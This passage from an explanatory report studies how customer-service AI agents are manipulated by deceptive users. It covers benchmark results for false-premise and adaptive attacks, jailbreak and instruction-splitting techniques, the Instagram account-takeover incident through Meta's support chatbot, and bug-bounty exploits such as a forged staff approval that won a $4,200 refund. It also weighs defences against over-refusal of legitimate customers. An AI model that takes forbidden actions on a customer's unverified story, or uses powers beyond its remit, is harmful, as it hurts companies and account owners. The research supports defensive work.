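4. The fourth conducts the conversation, adapts to the agent's replies and returns to the premise after a refusal.

A customer who wants to cancel a cheap, uninsured ticket because of a change of plans might decide in advance to claim that the ticket is insured, give a medical reason and avoid mentioning the fare type. An honest customer with insurance could send much the same message, so a filter for strange wording would have little to detect, and the agent has to look up the reservation.

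Nakash and colleagues ran each test four times, with GPT-4o playing the customer and up to 30 turns per conversation. The table shows how often the customer got the agent to take the forbidden action in the airline tests.

| Service agent | Merely asks, one try | Plans, one try | Merely asks, within four tries | Plans, within four tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 70.0% | 60% | 85% |
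| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3% | 71.3% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.5% | 67.5% | 65% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 52.5% | 80.0% | 75% | 100% |

*For Qwen2.5 and a customer who merely asks, the paper also gives 58.8% for one try and 65% within four.*

The 42.5% for GPT-4o comes from a customer who wants something the policy forbids but has no strategy for getting it, so it does not measure the effect of honest noise. The gap between 42.5% and 70.0% therefore shows how much planning adds. GPT-4o's weak grasp of the airline's rules probably explains much of the high starting figure, since the model also failed most of the ordinary airline tasks.

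General-purpose manipulation helped much less than a plan based on the policy. Against GPT-4o, emotional pressure succeeded in 50.0% of tries. Simple insistence and a false announcement that the old policy no longer applied each succeeded in 47.5%. A well-known role-play prompt that tells the model it has no restrictions succeeded in 35.0%, which is worse than merely asking. An operator who tested the agent with standard jailbreaks would have seriously underestimated the danger.

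Planning also worked well only when a capable model played the customer. With GPT-4o-mini as the customer and GPT-4o as the agent, planning raised the customer's success rate from 37.5% to just 42.5%. Across all 25 pairings of customer and agent models, the average rose from 46.7% to 61.1%. Each one-try rate comes from only 80 conversations, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

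#### Which part of the plan mattered

Nakash and colleagues removed parts of the simulated customer to see which ones it needed. GPT-4o played both sides.

| Customer | One try | Within four tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full planner | 70.0% | 85% |
| Without the list of facts to withhold | 67.5% | 85% |
| Without the extraction of relevant rules | 55.0% | 75% |
| Without the false premise | 46.6% | 60% |
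| Without the false premise or the list | 50.0% | 70% |
| Merely asks | 42.5% | 60% |

Without the false premise, the customer succeeded only slightly more often than one who simply asked. The paper describes withholding facts as important because an agent that detects bad intent usually refuses firmly, which ends the attack. But removing the list of facts to withhold lowered the planner's success rate by only 2.5 points, or two conversations in 80. The speaking model may have left those facts out without being told to.

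Persistence also helped the customers, according to the researchers' reading of the conversations. Agents often rejected the premise at first but accepted it when the customer raised it again later. The experiment did not measure the effect of persistence separately, although the simple insistence attack suggests that persistence achieves little without a plausible story.

#### Counting several tries

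The figures for several tries use a measure called pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success among $k$ of them is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. Suppose that one of four runs succeeded. There are six ways to choose two runs, and three of those pairs contain only failures. The chance of at least one success at $k = 2$ is therefore $1 - 3/6$, or 50%. At $k = 4$ it is 100%, so the 85% for GPT-4o means that 17 of the 20 tests failed at least once in four runs.

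For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced the opposite of pass@k, called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If the agent resists three of four attacks, its pass^2 is $3/6$, also 50%. This stricter measure suits honest customers' needs, while pass@k suits an attacker who can retry. A real customer could also learn from earlier runs, but the simulated customer in τ-break did not.

#### One simple rule in the shop

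The shop tests were much harder to beat. Against GPT-4o, the planner succeeded in 3 of 120 tries (2.5%), and the customer who merely asked never succeeded. Within four tries, the planner beat 6.7% of the tests. Qwen2.5 was the weakest agent, and planning raised the success rate against it from 18.3% to 31.7% in one try and from 40.0% to 46.7% within four.

The shop's new rule had no exceptions, and a tool gave the agent a clear answer. The airline's rules depend on the type of fare, insurance and the reason for the request, which gives a customer more to lie about. Even so, three of the five agents broke the shop's rule in more than 16% of tries against a planner, and GPT-4o-mini did in 15.8%. Blocking the order tools until the token check had succeeded would have prevented all of these breaches. Nakash and colleagues let the model decide whether to run the tools because they wanted to test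 that decision.

### Reminding the agent of its rules

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences that change only the text the agent receives. One marked off the policy and told the model that the policy outranked everything the user wrote. Another repeated the whole policy before each of the agent's replies. The third repeated only the rules relevant to the request, which a separate model selected. The table shows the airline results, averaged over the five agents.

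| Defence | Merely asks, one try | Plans, one try | Plans, within four tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.2% | 68.5% | 88% |
| Policy ranked above the user | 50.0% | 64.0% | 84% |
| Whole policy repeated | 42.3% | 56.8% | 79% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 34.0% | 51.5% | 76% |

*The first row uses the paper's main result for DeepSeek-V3. Its table of defences appears to repeat a result from a different attacker.*

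Ranking the policy above the user had little effect. Repeating the relevant rules helped most, but the benefit varied widely between agents. The one-try attack success rate fell from 70.0% to 36.2% for GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 did not improve. The paper's text puts the four-try rate with this defence above 80%, but only three of the five agents have rates that high. The listed rates average 76%, and GPT-4o's is 55%.

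Reminders probably fall short partly because a good lie makes a request appear to meet the rule. If the policy lets insured customers cancel and a customer falsely claims to be insured, repeating the policy does not expose the lie. The agent also has to treat the claim as unproven and check the record. The experiment did not measure whether reminders made agents refuse more legitimate requests.

All five agents date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now obsolete, so their rates are only of historical interest. Later work ran the same 20 airline tests on a newer model and measured how the defences affect permitted requests.

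### Checks in program code

The shop policy requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turned this rule into a function that compares the payment source with the refund target before the cancellation tool runs. The customer's story cannot change the result of this comparison.

Writing such checks seems manageable. For *Soteria* (2026), researchers took a few hours each to translate the airline and shop policies into formal rules, and spent most of that time reading the policy and checking the output. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a model that wrote 16 rules for the airline's six database-changing tools in one go. The rules gave the correct result in 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

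Mistakes in the rules are harder to avoid. A proof can show that the software applies a rule correctly, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right rule. *Soteria* reports that wrongly translated rules had to be corrected, and missing ones added, after examination of the results had begun. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers airline, shop and telephone-company policies with 45 rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Two of these rules are still stricter than the original policy, even though all were reviewed by hand.

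#### Permitted requests that the checks blocked

Overly strict checks can keep an agent from completing legitimate requests. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested ToolGuard, an existing set of coded checks, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 26 of the 50 tasks, the customer is entitled to a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 of these 26 tasks in all four runs without any guard, but only 5 with ToolGuard. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, went from one to none.

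A large part of the problem is that many rules concern what is said in the conversation. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of the 43 airline requirements this way, including rules that the agent must offer insurance and get a clear yes before booking. The checks they tested had access only to the proposed tool call and the database. The same booking call can be confirmed in one conversation and unconfirmed in another, and without the conversation, a check will treat both calls the same and get one wrong. If 80 of 100 identical calls are properly confirmed, the check can either allow the 20 improper ones or block the 80 proper ones.

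When ToolGuard blocked a call, it returned a fixed error message, and agents often changed the details and tried again. With Sonnet 4.6, the checks raised the share of completed changes made without a required look-up from 14.7% to 35.5%. They also blocked customers who were in the right.

Even so, coded checks are worth keeping, because most planned lies in the airline tests concern facts such as insurance or fare type, which the company has on record and code can read. Code is poorly suited to enforcing rules about the conversation, although an operator could record some of the events those rules depend on. For instance, if the customer confirms a booking by pressing a button, the software doesn't have to interpret the chat to check whether they agreed.

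### A second model that follows the procedure

Kang and colleagues' own defence, also called PolicyGuard, uses a second language model to review the conversation against a checklist before each change to the database. The second model either approves the change or tells the agent what is missing. With PolicyGuard, Sonnet 4.6 completed 15 of the 26 permitted changes in all four runs, two more than without a guard.

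PolicyGuard can still be fooled by false claims, though less often than an unguarded agent. In the other 24 airline tasks, the agent should refuse, and GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard correctly refused in all four runs of every task. It did so in only 21 tasks when the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, and in 23 when the customer falsely claimed that their identity had been verified. The unguarded agent refused in all four runs of 18 and 17 tasks, respectively.

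The same researchers later built a more active guard. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, had a model convert each policy into a flow chart of required steps. A second model then works through the chart each time the customer writes:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and finds where each one stood after the previous turn.
2. It moves forward through the steps that the conversation has satisfied. The customer's word is enough for a choice or consent, but a fact about eligibility counts only if a tool has confirmed it.
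3. It stops at the first unmet step and tells the agent what to do next.

The second step addresses the false premise. If a customer claims to have insurance, the agent does not continue until it has found the insurance in the reservation.

The table shows GPT-5.4's airline results as rates per run. The last column uses the 20 tests and the planning customer from τ-break.

| Guard | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Permitted changes completed correctly | Planned deception succeeded |
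|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Coded checks (ToolGuard) | 96.9% | 21.2% | |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 12.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 8.7% |

PolicyGuide cut successful deception by more than half and helped the agent complete more permitted requests, a much better result than either reminders or the coded checks achieved. The middle column reflects more than false refusals, because an agent can also fail by making the wrong change. The unguarded agent failed most of these tasks even though nothing blocked it.

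The lead over PolicyGuard in the last column is about three conversations out of 80, so it could easily be chance. Kang and colleagues also designed two of the three guards in the comparison. Even without a guard, GPT-5.4 was deceived 20.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o. Much of that improvement probably comes from the newer model, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

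PolicyGuide needs the separate model. When the acting agent had the flow chart in its instructions but no separate model, it did slightly worse on permitted airline changes than with no chart at all. This fits the weak result for instruction ranking in τ-break, where the agent also received better instructions and had to apply them alone.

The guard costs about $0.40 per airline conversation and made the test conversations nearly six times as long to complete. It also does not guarantee that unauthorised changes are blocked. The software intercepts the first one after a customer's message, gives the agent advice and then stops intercepting until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignored the advice and immediately repeated the call would succeed. If the second model breaks down, the conversation continues without it. An operator could address these weaknesses by combining PolicyGuide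 with a few coded checks for rules that depend only on the company's records.

### Newer tests with different attackers

#### Ten kinds of service desk

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) covered more types of business but tested each conversation in less depth. Its benchmark has 100 messages, across ten kinds of service, in which a customer tries to profit at the company's expense. Five models each wrote a single reply to each message, without tools. Two judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it complied, and 4 or more counted as a success for the customer.

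Airline support was by far the weakest, with an attack success rate of about 56%. A hotel front desk followed at about 28%. A bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline were between 13% and 17%, and a health-care portal and a second-hand marketplace were among the lowest, at roughly 2% to 6%. Each service received about ten messages, so the differences may reflect the particular scripts as much as the type of business.

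The most effective technique split a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking parts for the model to combine. It succeeded 26.2% of the time, compared with 10.2% for openly telling the model to ignore its instructions. Of the five models, DeepSeek v3.2 was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 26.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 the least, at 6.5%. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (22.5%) than against the older GPT-4o (8.5%), so a newer model is not always safer on a given test.

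Both judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the models tested. They ranked the techniques in the same order, but a person might still disagree with them. A success means only that the reply went along with the customer. As with the one-dollar car, the company would not necessarily have lost anything.

#### An attacker who learns from each refusal

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied what an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds. It had a record of every earlier attempt and reply, but the defender started each round without one, as a chatbot does when a customer opens a new conversation.

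In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates rose to 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and were still rising when the test ended.

Repetition alone does not explain the rise. In three scenarios, attackers who had 15 attempts and could see their earlier ones won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The attackers who won had to use what they had learned, unlike someone who resends a request with random typing noise.

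Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh and in 17 of 54 when it had access to the earlier rounds. This adds to the case for linking a customer's conversations, so that the agent has a record of earlier attempts when someone invents a new reason after each refusal.

Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% of trials against the others. A customer who shared a working approach could therefore help others exploit companies that used the same model in a similar way.

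#### One paragraph about where a claim comes from

Jain and colleagues then instructed the defending model, in an added paragraph, to trust the original task information over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 (40.7%) to 70 of 270 (25.9%).

The paragraph mainly helped against attacks that relied on false authority. In one scenario, the attacker forged an update to reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, and successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to zero. In another scenario of this type, they fell from 10 to zero. The paragraph made no difference when the attacker tried to coax out a secret password, which does not require contradicting any earlier information. Those attacks succeeded 18 times out of 45 both with and without the paragraph.

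This suggests giving service agents a simple instruction that company records outrank a customer's account of them. It is more specific than the instruction ranking in τ-break, which put the policy above the user but did not cover how to treat disputed facts. The comparison is only suggestive, because Jain and colleagues used newer models and did not test customer service. In many of their scenarios, the attacker's text arrived inside a document, and the defenders had no working tools.

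#### Matched requests from honest users

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with working tools in longer conversations, averaging 14.7 turns, on tasks from fields such as finance, software operations and office work. It also paired attacks with closely matched requests that the policy allowed, a comparison that τ-break lacks.

Adaptive attackers succeeded more often against every model than attackers who could not see the previous reply. The success rate rose from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o, from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 1% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most resistant model. Longer conversations were also riskier. GPT-4o failed in 5% of cases when the attacker had one turn and in 22% over the full conversation.

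The matched requests changed how good some of the models looked. Opus 4.6 was among the hardest to attack, but it completed only 74% of the permitted requests. Llama 3.3 70B completed 98%, but 7% of attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both measures, with 95% of permitted requests completed and 2% of attacks successful, so a model can be secure without refusing nearly everyone. Asif and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and some of the figures look inconsistent. For example, Llama 3.3 reportedly also refused 9% of the permitted requests, which brings its total to 107%.

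### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-4o appears in three of these benchmarks, with attack success rates of 70.0% in τ-break's airline tests, 8.5% in Zhang's and 22% in *BLINDSPOT*. Llama 3.3 ranges from 67.5% in τ-break to 7% in *BLINDSPOT*. The models did not become safer between one test and the next. The tests measured different things:

| Benchmark | Attacker's opportunity | What counts as success |
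|---|---|---|
| τ-break | One conversation of up to 30 turns, with the full policy in hand | The agent makes the forbidden change |
| Zhang | One message from a fixed script | Judge models rate the reply as compliant |
| Jain and colleagues | Up to 15 rounds, each in a new session | The output breaks a rule set for the scenario |
| *BLINDSPOT* | One long conversation, often adaptive | The agent causes a prohibited action or state |

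The rates also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Nakash and colleagues selected requests that an agent without a policy would grant, and Jain and colleagues revised scenarios that were too easy or too hard. Neither set is a random sample of what customers ask for, so none of the rates predicts what share of malicious customers would succeed at a real airline or how much money they would take.

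Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable, because the tasks and scoring stay the same. In τ-break, planning multiplied the success rate against GPT-4o by about 1.6. In *BLINDSPOT*, adaptation multiplied it by between 1.6 and 4, depending on the model. An operator can make a similar comparison with its own policy by sending each test request in three versions: a permitted one with careless typing, a forbidden one stated plainly, and a forbidden one with a prepared story. The first version would measure false refusals, which τ-break does not measure, and the difference between the other two would show how much the agent relies on customers telling the truth.

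## The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot

The simulated airline's agents often took a customer's word for facts that the airline had on record. In spring 2026, thieves exploited a similar gap in the support chatbot that Meta used to help people back into locked Instagram accounts. They gave an email address that did not belong to the account, and Meta's system sent a password-reset link there. By Meta's count, this may have compromised the accounts of up to 20,225 people.

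### Support for people who were locked out

Meta had good reason to make account recovery easier. In a letter to the company, the National Association of Attorneys General (2024) described a sharp rise in stolen accounts. Complaints to New York's attorney general about takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023, and 128 more arrived in January 2024. One user quoted in the letter said every attempt to get an answer from Meta had failed.

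Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a central support hub that December. It reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year and the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant worldwide in March 2026 (Meta, 2026). It promised that the assistant would act on some requests within Facebook and "in the future, on Instagram", in wording updated that month (Meta, 2025).

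Meta's *Customer support* page lists changing a user's contact information among the assistant's functions. According to the page, Meta has also begun helping logged-out users with account access, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada. Logged-out users are the hardest to serve safely because the system has not yet verified their identity.

### From the first thefts to the shutdown

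Meta described the incident in letters to state attorneys general. In its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta calls the affected product High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted" recovery tool, and never uses the word "chatbot". Screenshots and videos that journalists saw show people chatting with the Meta AI support assistant, so this assistant was apparently the part of the system that users dealt with.

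Gizmodo reports that, according to the filing in Maine, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) mentions a three-week spree, which does not fit these dates. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months. This could be right if the flaw was older than the first theft that Meta identified.

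Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on 31 May. That weekend, attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Others were after money. The people who published a video of the method claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. SecurityWeek also names the cosmetics retailer Sephora as a victim and mentions reports of stolen accounts on sale on the dark web.

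Meta says that on the day it identified the attack, it disabled the support tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty process had generated. It also put the affected accounts behind a mandatory security check and told their users to reset their passwords. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attacks apparently continued after Meta announced a fix. Some reports of later attacks may have come from owners who noticed an earlier theft late, but nothing published confirms or rules this out.

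A thief who got into an account may have been able to see the owner's email address, phone number, date of birth, posts, private messages, activity and linked services. Meta writes that it is "unaware of what, if any" personal information anyone accessed, so the thieves may have read private messages.

#### What the figure of 20,225 covers

Meta counted 20,225 users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had not enabled two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls this figure an upper bound because, in some cases, the person who reset the password and logged in may have been the rightful owner. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that "at least" 20,225 people were affected. Meta's description is more accurate for the number of accounts entered, but the count excludes users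 whose password a thief reset without managing to log in.

It is also unclear which countries the figure covers. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a total for the United States. The filings list 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 3.4 million inhabitants. At that rate, the United States would have roughly 6,700 victims. The total may therefore include people in other countries, although thieves looking for famous accounts may have found fewer of them in these two states.

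Whittaker also writes that Meta had notified the 20,225 people, but in its letter of 5 June the company said only that it intended to. ClaimDepot gives 19 June as the planned date for the notices. No regulator or court appears to have published findings on the incident since then, and Meta does not seem to have released a fuller technical account.

#### Conflicting reports on two-factor authentication

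Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass this step, and Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let them complete it. But Meta says attackers could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

Meta's version is better supported, because the attackers agreed with it. According to Krebs on Security, the people who released the video said the method failed on every account with two-factor authentication, and they had no obvious reason to play down their success. The confusion may come from a one-time code that the assistant sent to the new email address. The code resembles a second factor, but it proves only that whoever typed the address can read mail there. If Meta is wrong on this point, its count is also too low, because it left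 out every account with two-factor authentication.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to compare the address the user gave with the addresses on record. In symbols, the system should have sent a link to address $e$ for account $a$ only if

$$e \in E(a)$$

where $E(a)$ is the set of email addresses already associated with that account. When the address was not in the set, the system sent the link anyway instead of rejecting the request.

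404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a plain request to link a new address. The attacker didn't invent a rule, forge a system message or wear the model down over many turns. Many reports nevertheless say that hackers tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and equally vulnerable to persuasion. That is a fair general warning, supported by the negotiation and vending-machine cases, but it poorly describes what is publicly known about this attack.

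The attacker lied about owning the account, but a locked-out owner could have sent exactly the same words, so the model could not have distinguished the two from the wording alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting its support system to a chatbot that could skip the whole recovery process.

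Meta's wording is too generous, however. In its letter, Meta first describes a vulnerability in "an AI-assisted account recovery system" and then says that the tool worked properly. Both statements can be true only if the tool excludes the code that carried out its requests, a distinction that account owners have no reason to care about. Meta also chose to let a conversation with an unidentified person trigger a password reset, which made the missing check far more dangerous.

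Techdirt blames a rushed release. Nobody has published evidence of how Meta tested the tool. But if the fault occurred whenever an address did not match, as the letter suggests, a single test with a wrong address would have revealed it. Such a fault would differ from the rare failures that an attacker finds only after sending thousands of noisy messages.

The two explanations are compatible. The attacker lied, the chatbot passed the request on, and the code acted without checking it. Meta has not published the model's instructions or the logs, so it is possible that the model was supposed to compare the addresses and failed. That would strengthen the critics' argument, but leaving the comparison to the model would still have been a mistake.

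#### What a more sceptical model could have done

The model might have stopped some thefts if it had been more likely to ask further questions or refuse to continue. But the answers to questions about a public figure are often easy to find, and a thief can retry. Even if each try had only a 5% chance of success, a thief who made 20 independent tries would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

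A sceptical model would also refuse some genuine owners. Someone who has just lost an account may be upset, write in a second language or misremember when they opened it. Some owners have also lost access to their old mailbox, so they ask for a link to be sent to a new address, just as a thief would. A model that distrusts this request will turn away many of the people the service exists to help. Code that checks the request against the company's records does not depend on how anyone writes, and it stops the thief every time if it works correctly.

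#### What happens when an honest user mistypes an address

An account owner who mistyped their email address would apparently have triggered the same fault, because Meta's description covers any address "not previously associated with the account", whatever the user's motive. The system would have sent the link to the mistyped address. Often that address would not exist, and the owner would have waited for a message that never came. Otherwise, a stranger would have received a link they had not requested and would probably have ignored it.

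The software fault is the same in both cases, but the thief chooses a mailbox they control. Techdirt puts the number of active Instagram accounts at roughly 3 billion, so even the full 20,225 would be about one account in 150,000. The average risk was tiny, but an account without two-factor authentication had almost no protection against a thief who knew the method.

The fault would also have helped owners who had lost their old mailbox, since they could give a new, correct address and quickly get back into their account. This may be why Meta expects to find some rightful owners in its total. An operator who tracks only completed recoveries would count a theft as a success. A more useful figure is the number of reset links sent to addresses that are not on record, which should have been zero. If the 20,225 cases were spread evenly over the 44 days, there would have been about 460 a day.

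### Moving the decision out of the conversation

The incident points to a defence in which ordinary code establishes who the user is and what they may do, and the model only helps them make the request. This follows the same principle as coded checks of refund and booking rules, but identity suits it better, because the relevant facts are on record and don't depend on how the model interprets a conversation. For a password reset, the process could work like this:

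1. The chatbot asks which account the person wants to recover and passes on only the account name.
2. The program looks up the email address on record and sends the link there. The tool has no field for another address, so neither the user nor the model can supply one.
3. The chatbot gives the same reply whether or not the account exists, so that a stranger can't use it to find out who has an account.
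4. An owner who no longer has the old mailbox goes through a separate process with stronger proof, such as a device they have used before. A waiting period and a warning to the old address give the real owner time to object.

Leaving out the address field is safer than checking what the user types into it, because a programmer could forget the check and a user could mistype the address. But the fourth step slows down honest users, and some will not have the proof. Meta plans to verify every address against existing account information before it relaunches the tool. This would fix the flaw, but owners who have changed their email address would still need another way to regain access.

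Least privilege is the related principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. A chatbot talking to someone who isn't logged in should be able to start account recovery but not change the account's email address. Once the person has logged in, the chatbot should be able to change only that person's account. The software should take the account number from the login session rather than from the conversation, so that a user can't access another account by naming it.

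In practice, companies often give their agents much broader powers. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster for the August 2026 DEF CON security conference, Beede reports on a month of attacks on two AI assistants that a company used internally. The assistants acted with the permissions of powerful service accounts instead of those of the person making the request. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone with little authority can get it to use its own authority for them.

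A year earlier, SC Media reported a demonstration by a researcher named Sharbat, who modelled a customer-service agent on a real company's and got it to email him the contents of a customer database. Sharbat observed that such agents often have filters on their input and output, but "no filter between the LLM and its tools". A filter for harmful language would have had little to block in the Instagram attack either, since the request was polite and ordinary.

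The Instagram case also shows the limits of this defence, because by Meta's account the part that failed was ordinary code. Moving a check out of the model helps only if the program performs it, so the operator has to test each tool directly, without the chatbot, using a wrong address, another person's account and a logged-out session. A second, independent check helps when the first is missing. If Meta and the attackers are right, two-factor authentication in Instagram's login software stopped thieves who already had a working reset link, but it protected only owners who had turned it on.

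### Limiting what a voice agent can read

Tests of simulated phone services give some idea of how much the design of an agent's access matters. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested seven speech models as agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's words, and a speech program spoke them. Each model faced each type of attack ten times from each of five personas, such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person. An attempt could last up to ten turns, and a language model judged from the transcript whether it had succeeded.

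The researchers compared two ways of connecting the agent to customer records. With direct access, the agent could read the raw records and check a caller's details itself. With query-only access, it had to send requests to an intermediate program and never saw the records. In another test with direct access, three people instead of the attack program made the calls. The table shows averages over the seven models, calculated from the rates in the paper.

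| Attack | Direct access, simulated callers | Query-only access, simulated callers | Direct access, human callers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Get past the identity check | 13.5% | 0% | 17.7% |
| Obtain private information | 19.1% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Gain extra privileges | 14.5% | 8.5% | 14.9% |
| Plant false information | 10.1% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| Get help with unrelated tasks | 56.3% | 57.4% | 54.1% |

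Limiting access eliminated successful attacks of the first two kinds for all seven models, including the weakest. An agent can't read out a record it never received, and it can't approve a caller if another program decides whether the security answer is correct. No instruction or reminder in the airline tests had an effect this large. But if each result of zero is based on only 50 attempts, the true rate for a single model could still be as high as about 6%. The defense also depends on the intermediate program working properly, and Instagram's recovery system did not.

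Query-only access did much less against the other attacks. In these, the attack program's instructions for the bank included valid login details, so it played a genuine customer who wanted more than the bank allows. Checking a caller's identity is therefore not enough, because the system must also limit what that caller can get. For example, if an agent can raise a credit limit, the tool's code needs to enforce a maximum that the agent can't exceed, whatever the caller says. The high rates in the last row are less worrying, since an agent fails that test by telling a joke or answering a homework question.

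The human callers got past the identity check more often than the simulated ones on every model, by between 3.2 and 5.2 percentage points. Results for the other attacks were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that people are better at improvising when an agent asks them to prove who they are. There were only three callers, so the difference could reflect their individual talents, and the researchers call for a larger study. Still, the result matches the fraud tests on personal assistants, where human-written attacks also did better. Li and colleagues did not test human callers against query-only access, so we don't know whether improvisation helps when the agent does not make the decision.

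A caller's manner affected the success rate much less than the agent's access did. On average across the models, no persona changed the rate by more than a few percentage points, and male and female voices got similar results. This is consistent with the view that the Instagram incident happened because the chatbot's access was badly designed, rather than because the model was too easily swayed by a person's manner.

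The exact rates may be unreliable. The paper's text gives 20.8% as the highest rate for getting past the identity check, while its main table gives 18.0%. With fifty attempts, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, but many of the published figures are not, so the averages must include something the paper does not explain. The bank agent was instructed never to refuse to help, which probably made some attacks easier. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current.

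### Weak identity checks in other service chatbots

At DEF CON in August 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire presented attacks on customer-service agents at several companies. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes that let companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, without automated scanning tools. The payments suggest that companies took at least some of the flaws seriously. But the article names few of the targets and omits how many agents resisted, so it can't show how common such flaws are. Intigriti also has a commercial interest in the subject.

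Many of the weaknesses lay in the checks around the model:

- Some agents accepted the sender shown on an email as proof of identity, although a sender can falsify it.
- A chatbot limited the number of wrong verification codes, but a variation in how the user wrote the same email address reset the count. Where the limit worked, an attacker could sometimes continue on the company's phone line.
- Some phone systems trusted the caller's number or asked questions with answers that were easy to guess.
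- In one case, two parts of a system interpreted the same address differently. The customer logged in as themselves and received another customer's data.

The first and last of these resemble the Instagram fault, because the system treated something the user supplied as a verified identity. All of them can occur even when the model is hard to trick. A company can fix them by converting each address to a standard form, linking it to one account number and using that number in every later step. It should also count each account's failed code attempts across chat, email and phone combined.

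Other attacks did mislead the agent. In one, the attacker wrote an email that appeared to quote an earlier approval by the company's staff, and the agent issued a refund of $4,200. Code could have prevented this by checking for the approval in the company's records, which customers can't alter.

Human approval was not always a reliable substitute. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails that show one text to the employee and another to the agent, so the employee may approve a harmless-looking request while the agent follows a different one. Before a person approves a refund or an account change, the software should therefore show them the exact tool call, with the amount, account and destination, instead of the customer's message or the agent's summary.

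## Anthropic's input and output classifiers and their cost to honest users

Code can check an email address against a company's records, but it can't tell whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Detecting that kind of harm requires reading the text itself. Anthropic guards its general assistant, Claude, with classifiers that read conversations and intervene when one seems to concern a forbidden subject. Since January 2025, Anthropic has tested how much effort attackers need to get past these classifiers and how often the classifiers get in the way of honest users.

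### From written rules to training examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer has trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every such request in a subject. They worried most about universal jailbreaks because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps. Someone without expertise would need detailed answers about most of those steps and couldn't easily spot a wrong answer.

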